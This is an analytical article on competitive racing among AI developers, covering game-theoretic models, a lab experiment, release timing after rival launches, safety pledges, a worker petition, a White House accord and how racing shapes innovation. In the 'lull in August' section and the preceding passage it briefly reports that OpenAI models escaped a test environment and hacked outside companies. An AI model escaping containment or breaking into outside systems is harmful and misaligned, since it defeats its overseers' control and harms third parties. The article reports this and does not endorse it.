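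Even that depends on safety knowledge building up over time. If it didn't, waiting would only prolong the danger, and developers wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The common rule is also the best one for the developers, but it may not be best for everyone else. Gan leaves out what customers lose by getting better AI later and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry.

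### When can developers hold back without a rule?

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share at the start and keeps it. Developers can't slow down later in response to a rival slowing down, or speed up to punish a rival that hasn't. This partly explains why Gan finds that a voluntary pledge wouldn't hold.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also have firms make a single choice, this time about how to divide resources between speed and safety. Their model splits a fixed amount of computing power among the firms, whereas in Gan's model each new developer brings its own. The race still gets faster and more dangerous as firms join, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

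When there are enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they race, so they may as well try to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about the effects of one firm's restraint. They find that if a company can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all the companies can end up better off.

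Restraint can work better still if firms watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed and decide only when to stop for good. Suppose one more month of progress would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carries a 3% chance of ending them. The firm would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk starts to outweigh the gain, because one firm can safely stop there knowing that the other will follow.

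Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result from Gan largely because of who controls the danger in each model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leading firm, so once one firm stops, the other alone decides whether the danger continues. In Gan's model, each of the two remaining developers controls only a third of the original danger and still competes with the other.

Stopping is harder when rivals are slow to notice it, because the firm that stops loses ground until the other finds out. If this takes too long, both may race until disaster. Lack of trust is worse, because firms always race until disaster if each thinks its rival is very likely to be the kind that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

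In the later paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and resume after a pause. Safety improves at a constant rate g, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the danger firms would face if they raced.

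| Danger from racing | What firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race, but not hold back permanently |
| λ between the two limits | Either race or hold back |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Hold back, but not always race |

The limits come from comparing the danger with the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing from top speed to the pace of safety. If both firms slow down, each gives up less, because its rival's progress no longer hurts it as much. If the danger is above the upper limit, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

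Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from the paper, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.9, and the limits are 0.5 and 1. Two firms that are level would each earn 16% more by keeping pace with safety than by racing. But if a firm that is slightly ahead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again after the rival catches up, it earns 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

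These models differ on whether greater danger makes firms more careful. It does in both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it does not, because the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. That reasoning makes sense if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys first, but it fails if one firm's restraint can lead another to hold back.

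In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh discuss how greater danger can also prolong a race if the danger remains after firms stop. A firm that faces a high risk whatever it does has less future profit to protect, so it is more willing to accept additional risk.

The models also give different results on the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know each other's abilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden abilities make restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong's teams act only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond when a rival breaks away, and the threat of that response discourages each firm from doing so.

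Keeping new models internal weakens this threat in the middle range of danger, where a developer's restraint depends on what its rivals do. Suppose safety improves half as fast as firms can advance at top speed, and a developer hides its new models for 114 days, the estimated wait before Claude Fable 5's release. If it starts racing while its rival advances only as fast as safety improves, it can build a lead worth 57 days of full-speed progress before the rival sees any of it.

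## What do developers do when a rival pulls ahead, and can one slow down alone?

When a rival pulls ahead, developers move people and computing power to the product under threat and may release finished models days or weeks early. There is little sign that they can train better models much faster on demand. A developer can hold back on its own for a few weeks without losing its position. No leading developer has stopped research for long enough to show how a longer pause would affect its position.

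### How people behave in a simulated race

The formal models assume that developers work out their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people do. They paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

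The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

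Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players with a maximum risk of 90% made unsafe moves about as often as those with a maximum of 60%. A player's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice among gambles, didn't predict unsafe moves either.

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A single unsafe move wins the whole prize and, even with a 90% maximum, carries only a 10% chance of a setback (90% × 1/9). A player who makes one can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Those players seem to have made unsafe moves somewhat more often, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction of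 the difference.

In an unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a player's odds of choosing an unsafe move were about twice as high if the rival had just made one. In the type of statistical model they had registered in advance, however, the odds rose by only about a third. Chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 6% of the time.

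The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe move. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and the pattern seems to have disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe move. In Kassab and Xie's patent race, where effort cost money, followers put in the least effort. In this game, the faster move paid more in every round and the risk came later, so followers had less reason to give up.

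An experiment like this can show whether people tend to match a rival's risk-taking, but not how much competition increases risk-taking, because every player had a rival and the rules of competition never changed. Players also bore all the risk of their own moves, whereas an AI developer's mistakes can harm other people.

Players also knew much more about their rivals than AI developers do, because the screen showed each rival's last move and accumulated risk. An AI developer sees when its rivals release models but rarely knows how much testing they have done, so it may be responding to a guess.

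### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google soon declared a "code red", an internal alarm, because ChatGPT might threaten its search business. Google already had a chatbot in development, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

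It is unclear how much time that implies. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. If Pichai meant a few months after ChatGPT, Bard arrived roughly on schedule. If he meant a few months after Bard, competition brought the launch forward by that long. He was also looking back almost three years later and had a reason to suggest Google had not been far behind.

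There is better evidence that Google released its chatbot before it was ready. Pichai said that when ChatGPT appeared, Google's own product "still had a lot of issues" and was not good enough for people to accept from Google. Div recalls in *From Code Red to Code Red* that a demonstration at Bard's subsequent launch contained a factual error. Google may have lowered its standard for release, but this evidence doesn't show which tests, if any, it cut short. Haste in early 2023 also can't explain all of Google's mistakes, since its AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks more than a year later.

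### OpenAI after Gemini 3

In late 2025 the positions reversed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a code red. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

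OpenAI had finished most, and perhaps all, of the work on GPT-5.2 before the code red memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had been building the model "for many months" and that the code red helped with the release but did not determine its date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so it must have existed before the code red. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives also said it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3.

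Even so, OpenAI seems to have changed the release date. According to Sun (2025), The Verge reported that the company had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and moved it up to the 9th. The same report described the model as ready for release, according to Hall in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following 'code red' declaration*. These accounts are compatible with Simo's if OpenAI had already finished the model and just released it sooner. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, so the code red brought it forward by 20 days at most. At 14 index points a year, that is a one-time gain of less than one point.

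OpenAI had also planned to speed up its releases before the code red. GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came out only 29 days after GPT-5.1. Even if OpenAI had waited until the last day of December, the second gap would have been only 49 days, so at least 48 days of the 68-day reduction were already planned. The code red did not cause that part of the speedup, though general rivalry may have.

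The code red may have had more effect on later models. Two days before the release, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the code red was meant to push on "the rate at which we see improvement" in certain areas, according to Fortune (2025). But Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on a video app and the company's pursuit of AGI. ChatGPT may therefore have improved faster without AI research as a whole speeding up.

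Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, and OpenAI hoped to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Developers evidently react to expected losses before they know how large the losses will be.

None of these reports identifies a safety test that OpenAI shortened. Simo said the company releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. The weeks of customer trials offer only limited reassurance, because those customers were mainly testing the model's performance.

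### Four developers in three days

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released new models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Altman told CNBC that everyone was releasing updates faster, partly because people had come back from summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，"模型疲劳"问题凸显* (2026). Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, thought the timing was not a coincidence.

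Developers can often tell what their rivals are preparing. Noah Faro, head of technology at Farsight, a start-up that makes AI for finance, told CNBC that developers can watch how much cloud computing is available because they all rent from the same few suppliers. Gossip also travels quickly in the industry.

If four developers each picked a release date at random from the first ten weekdays of September, all four dates would fall within three days of each other about 5% of the time. That is weak evidence of deliberate timing. But reporters wrote about this week because it was unusually busy, and a shared holiday would bunch the releases together anyway.

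Nobody can train a large model in two days. Faro described most of that week's releases as point updates to existing models. The exception was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the product of years of research. A developer that learned of a rival's plans could have brought its launch forward by a few days, but it might just as easily have delayed it.

The most worrying evidence about safety work that year comes from the months before these launches. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is evidence that executives neglected warnings, but it doesn't show that a rival's progress was the reason.

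### From a promise to pause alone to a call to pause together

Anthropic used to promise that it would slow down alone if necessary. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under this policy, Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

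Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

That argument assumes that rivals would not slow down in response, and the formal models differ on whether they would. Gan finds that rivals slow down only a little when one developer holds back, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment can make everyone more careful.

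Anthropic may have lost credibility. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. This loss of trust would make a joint slowdown harder to arrange, because each company would need to believe the others' promises.

Anthropic still held back its strongest model, Mythos, for an estimated 114 days that spring. So a company can delay a release without having promised to, but its staff can keep using the model for research in the meantime.

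On 4 June, five days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). They said a real pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). They accepted that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but thought this would mostly change who was in front.

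A critic quoted by Willison (2026) pointed out a step that Anthropic could take alone. The laboratory with the best model could stop using it for frontier AI research while letting everyone else use it, and the critic argued that the frontier would then stop advancing. The critic did not want a slowdown and was questioning Anthropic's consistency. The frontier might still advance, because a close rival could overtake the leader and keep going. But the leader could keep selling its best product, so this step would cost it less at first than withdrawing a model.

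### What the petition asked for

On 28 July employees of the main American developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed.

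The statement describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now. A policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

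This limited request probably helped the letter attract so many signatures. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down or disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording played down the danger.

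Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition is therefore good evidence that many people inside the companies wanted the option of a joint slowdown, but weaker evidence that the companies would use that option, since supporting the petition required very little of them.

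### The lull in August

OpenAI slowed down for a while that summer. In July its models escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, and Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In mid-August it was still holding back some frontier development, which it called "pacing", while it worked on wider problems with its models' behaviour.

Other developers also seemed quieter. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the period to a motor race slowed by a safety car, except that AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. Siegler suggests that the laboratories may have been frightened by what their models could do or short of computing power. They may also have wanted to cut spending before selling shares to the public, or hoped that talk of danger would lead to rules that kept newcomers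 out.

Government action makes the lull even harder to interpret. US officials had made Fable 5 unavailable for several weeks, and Nolan reports that they had also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The White House was also planning to check frontier models before their release.

OpenAI's pause still shows that a developer can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI paused because of a serious failure of its own, so the pause is little evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. The pause was also too short to prevent the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September.

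Three days after that launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved its safety problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause two days later, arguing that China would not join one.

### The accord and the antitrust problem

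Companies that want to slow down together may not be free to agree on it themselves. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), New York legislators called on all frontier laboratories on 4 September to immediately set up a jointly negotiated "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with independent checks. Two weeks later, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

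Agreements between rivals to limit what they produce generally raise antitrust concerns, because customers may end up with worse products or higher prices. An agreement to delay better AI models could raise similar concerns, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that work on safety need not wait for one. A legal limit on the pace of development would mostly avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

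On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord's reported terms do not limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

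Audits might slow a developer if it waited for an auditor's approval before each release, though the reported terms don't require that. The president backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). More computing power would tend to speed up progress.

Amodei called the accord only "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

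### Did the pace change?

The public record shows a longer wait for a new leading model in the summer, but no lasting slowdown. Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index for about 12 weeks, from 9 June until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. No model had led for that long since o1. But GPT-6 Astra, released two days after Fable 5.1, scored in line with the earlier trend.

A short pause could still have happened without showing up in the index. If every developer had stopped for a month, the best score would have been only about 1.2 points below the trend, which is less than the margin of error of roughly three points on a single model's score. To find out whether the August pauses slowed research, outsiders would need training schedules or scores for internal models.

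Nothing obvious changed after the accord either. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all kept releasing new models that autumn. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, which delayed one product by about a month, but nobody has linked the cancellation to the accord.

### Is competition a reason or an excuse?

One reason to think competition forces developers to hurry is that people at rival companies consistently describe the pressure. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI's code red shows that the pressure also affects decisions, since the company delayed projects that would have earned money in order to defend ChatGPT.

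If the claim is true, a single company that held back would also achieve little. A developer that cares about safety might then reasonably prefer to stay at the front, where it can influence rules and study the most capable models.

The opposing case is that "we can't stop unless everyone does" is a convenient belief for a profitable company. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

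A company's position on an audit law is a good test of its sincerity, because the law would apply to its rivals as well. Fear of falling behind can explain why a developer avoids a costly safety measure that its competitors don't have to take, but not why it opposes requiring that measure of everyone. A company may have other objections, such as a badly written bill or different rules in each state, so one lobbying campaign doesn't prove that it is insincere. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

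Recent history suggests that AI companies overstate how much a short delay would hurt them. Anthropic could not sell Claude Fable 5 for several weeks in the summer, yet in early September private investors still valued the company at nearly $1 trillion, and its next model briefly took the lead. This was not a full test of slowing down alone, because Anthropic could keep doing research and the government delayed OpenAI too.

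Anthropic had also done well while it was behind. Its revenue grew sixfold between August 2025 and April 2026, although its best model in September 2025 was about 11 weeks behind OpenAI's at the current rate of progress. A company could clearly survive being that far behind, at least if it was strong in programming and catching up quickly.

A developer that stopped research for 11 weeks would be in a harder position, because its rivals would pull away and its staff and investors might leave. It might also fear losing permanently to whoever first builds much stronger AI, and nobody can tell from current sales how likely that is.

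## Does racing favour refinement over new ideas?

Racing seems to improve and spread new ideas better than it produces them. OpenAI developed the first reasoning models over several years, mostly while it was far ahead of its rivals. Three rivals had their own within six months of its first release. This is only one case, though, and in economic theory competition can lead rivals to take either more risks or fewer.

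### Why rivals prefer quick projects

A developer can work on a small improvement that will probably succeed or on a slow project that may fail. Close competition makes the slow project less attractive because customers may leave before it is finished, and each improvement rivals make in the meantime reduces what the project will earn.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives an example with two medical projects. In an epidemic, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value because fewer people still need it. Developing the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13, while developing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11, so everyone should start with the vaccine.

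Suppose the drug takes half as long to find as the vaccine, delay doesn't reduce the value of either project, and all the firms turn to the remaining project once the first is finished. The table shows what each firm can expect if they all start with the vaccine, and what one firm can expect if it alone starts with the drug.

| Firms | Everyone starts with the vaccine | One firm switches to the drug |
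|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.17 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 1.63 | 1.76 |

With two firms, both do best by working on the vaccine. With four, a firm gains by switching away from it, because its chance of being first to find something rises from 25% to 40%. Adding firms makes being first more important and having the best product less important.

Bryan and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the projects that drug companies began in the first half of 2020, before large government subsidies for Covid-19 vaccines. In the best allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. Only 10.2% of that gap would have remained if firms had earned the full value of their inventions to society. Racing therefore explains a small part of the shortage, which arose mostly because vaccine makers earn too little of their vaccines' value to society.

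Competition can also draw too many researchers to the same problem. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives an example with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in a given period. Two researchers working on the same problem have a combined chance of only 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

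Over two periods, the researchers would produce slightly more in total by starting on different problems (2.55) than by both starting on the valuable one (2.50). But a researcher who leaves the valuable problem to the other can expect only 0.90 instead of 1.25, so both start on it. In a rough calculation with many researchers and problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that the best allocation of researchers could be worth about 20% more than the competitive one.

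The crowded problem in this example is the more valuable one, so crowding doesn't always mean that people are making small improvements. Hopenhayn and Squintani note, however, that a popular area may consist of incremental work that is going well. Reinforcement learning for language models fits that description. Firms may also be too ambitious. Bryan and Lemus (2017) find in *The direction of innovation* that firms race towards easy projects but also pursue difficult ones when they can keep more of the value.

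The cost of releasing a product can also affect whether firms finish radical innovations. *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) models two firms that can make small improvements or pursue a radical innovation that takes two breakthroughs. If releasing is cheap, a firm that makes the first breakthrough puts it on sale immediately so that its rival can't do so first. The rival then learns from it, and both firms may abandon the second breakthrough if it is not worth enough by itself. A high cost of release encourages firms to finish the whole project.

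Releasing an AI system costs little compared with the clinical trials a new drug needs, so by the logic of Llambias and Murphy's model, developers will probably release unfinished advances. It is less clear that they will then give up on the full innovation. If the full innovation is valuable enough, early releases speed it up in the model, because both firms can build on the first step.

### Why a developer that is behind may gamble

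A risky project can be the better choice for a developer that is behind. Suppose a developer trails the leader by 6 index points. A refinement would certainly gain it 2 points, while a new method has a 20% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise gains nothing. Both gain 2 points on average, but if the leader does not improve, only the new method can put the developer in front. A developer that is 6 points ahead would stay in front either way, so it does not have this reason to gamble.

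Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader plays safe and the follower takes risks throughout a long race. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* also finds that a follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. However, Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, identify a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant.

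A follower also has a reason to try a different method from the leader's, even a worse one. Suppose the best method has a 50% chance of producing the next advance and a less popular one has a 40% chance. If both developers use the best method and succeed or fail together, the gap never changes. A follower that uses the other method has a 20% chance of closing the gap by a step (0.4 × 0.5) and a 30% chance of falling another step behind (0.5 × 0.6). It loses ground on average but has some chance of catching up.

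*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) proves a result of this kind for two firms whose methods are nearly equally promising. If one method is much better, both firms use it. Cabral compares the race to sailing, where the leader of two boats can copy the other's course. The best strategy is much less clear with more boats, and AI has at least four strong developers.

Firms must also be able to afford to gamble on new ideas. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews models a race in which firms can try "crazy" ideas as well as ordinary ones. When the crazy ideas are made cheaper, the follower works harder if it is far behind. It works less hard if it is close, partly because falling behind now does it less harm. How easily AI developers can try a new idea depends largely on how much computing power they can spare.

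### How OpenAI developed reasoning models

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its MathGen team was teaching models to solve high-school competition mathematics. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes that work as instrumental to OpenAI's later reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, 22 months after ChatGPT.

The method combined two older ideas. Deep reinforcement learning had been fashionable in the late 2010s, especially for programs that played games, but many researchers lost interest when GPT-3 and similar models did so well without it. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that game-playing programs had improved greatly when they could think for longer. The researchers wanted language models to do the same but didn't know how.

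Brown said that much of the research failed but that OpenAI's leaders kept investing in it. Lightman was not convinced until a model trained with the new method scored higher in mathematics than any of the team's specialised systems. The model also backtracked from mistakes to try other approaches, which Lightman had not expected of a language model.

The timing doesn't suggest that a close race produced the idea. OpenAI was working on it when GPT-4 had no serious rival, and a company a year ahead can tolerate some failures. OpenAI also took the risk while leading, contrary to the simple prediction that leaders avoid risks.

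OpenAI might have done the same work in a closer race, because it was also pursuing AGI, a much larger prize. Brown had doubted that the company was focused on AGI until his first day, when Altman told the whole staff that it was the priority. A developer that expects an enormous reward for reaching AGI may fund years of uncertain research even if rivals are close.

Competition may have affected the release of o1 more than the research behind it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place in June 2024, one point ahead of OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI regained first place in September with o1-mini, a smaller model launched alongside o1-preview. OpenAI staff debated whether people would be disappointed, since the new models were not better at everything. The company then waited three months to release the full o1.

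Llambias and Murphy's model would predict that a firm trying to get in before its rivals would release a preview first, as OpenAI did. But Lightman said OpenAI releases models partly to learn what people use them for and where they fail. OpenAI also continued the work after the early release. The two releases each raised the best score on Epoch AI's index by about 6 points, and further reasoning models followed.

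### How quickly rivals matched the method

OpenAI hid the text of o1's reasoning from users, partly to make the model harder for competitors to copy, and Brown compared this with keeping the model's weights secret. Outsiders still worked out the general idea. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* identified the main ingredients as long chains of reasoning and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

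The next table compares the first reasoning model from each of four developers in Epoch AI's data with a recent ordinary model from the same developer.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gain in points | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-preview | 6.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 130 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.0 | 131 |
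| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 165 |

DeepSeek and Anthropic gained about as much as OpenAI had, which suggests they had learned the valuable part of the method. The individual figures are rough because each score could be off by several points and the models also differed in other ways.

How long rivals took to catch up depends on which model they are measured against. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4 points higher than o1-preview in January 2025, but 3 points lower than the full o1 from the month before. No rival beat o1 on the index until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, open-weight models took about eight and a half months to catch up.

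Some of the knowledge later spread when researchers changed companies. OpenAI credited 21 researchers with the foundations of o1. Less than a year after o1's release, Meta had hired five of them for its new superintelligence group, according to The Million Dollar Way (2025), and had offered some recruits more than $100 million.

### What fast copying does to the next idea

Copying shortens the time an inventor can profit from being ahead. OpenAI stayed in first place for 200 days after it released o1-mini, about four times as long as a typical leading model. If we count only days in first place and ignore costs, a new method that would bring 200 days is a better choice than a refinement certain to bring 49, provided the method has more than about a 25% chance of success (49/200). If rivals could copy the method in 100 days, it would need more than a 49% chance.

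OpenAI's researchers had no clear path to success when they started the reasoning project. A company focused only on gaining its next lead over rivals might have rejected the project. It might also have preferred to wait for someone else to do the difficult work, since DeepSeek and Anthropic got a similar gain without going through OpenAI's failed attempts. But if every developer waited, there would be no method to copy.

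The inventor still has the advantage of more experience with the method, and can start improving it while rivals are catching up. OpenAI used o3, another reasoning model, to retake first place from Gemini 2.5 Pro after only 16 days. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that large-scale reinforcement learning kept producing better results as it used more computing power, much as earlier kinds of training had.

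Fast copying can increase the reward for individual researchers. If a rival will pay $100 million for someone who knows how a method works, researchers have a strong reason to invent one. But their employers have less reason to fund research that staff may soon take to a rival. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

### Are developers all doing the same research?

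AI research had stopped becoming more varied even before ChatGPT, according to *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), which analysed the topics of AI papers posted online. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones but had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The present race began later, so it can't have caused this pattern. Researchers may simply have moved to the methods that worked.

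Jerry Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019 and helped create o1, told an interviewer that companies take fewer risks in research because they are trying not to fall behind in an "extremely brutal and demanding race", Business Insider (2026) reported. He left OpenAI in January 2026 to pursue research that was "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

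In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek says all the big laboratories are refining the same basic design, the transformer, and selling products that most users can't tell apart. Tworek would rather look for new designs, or models that keep learning while people use them.

Tworek's first-hand account is good evidence of how the work felt from inside, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Tworek also blames rigid teams that struggle to work together, and salaries so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs. A large company with no rivals could have the same problems. Tworek was also leaving to do a different kind of research, and so had a reason to argue that it is neglected.

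A shortage of computing power gives established laboratories another reason to avoid speculative work. Fortune (2026) reports that they often complain of having too little to serve their customers, train their next models and do exploratory research all at once. Newer laboratories have few or no customers, so they can devote most of their computing power to research. But they may struggle to get enough chips, because suppliers put the big companies first for their large orders.

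It is too early to say whether newcomers will supply the missing ideas. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first scored models in July 2026. The better of the two scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, about what GPT-5 had scored eleven months earlier. That is a respectable result for a new company, but not a large enough advance to show that a risky new approach had succeeded.

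### Competing for scores

Developers that want to be first need a way to show that they are ahead, so they have a reason to raise their models' scores on the best-known tests. Sometimes the scores rise without the models getting better.

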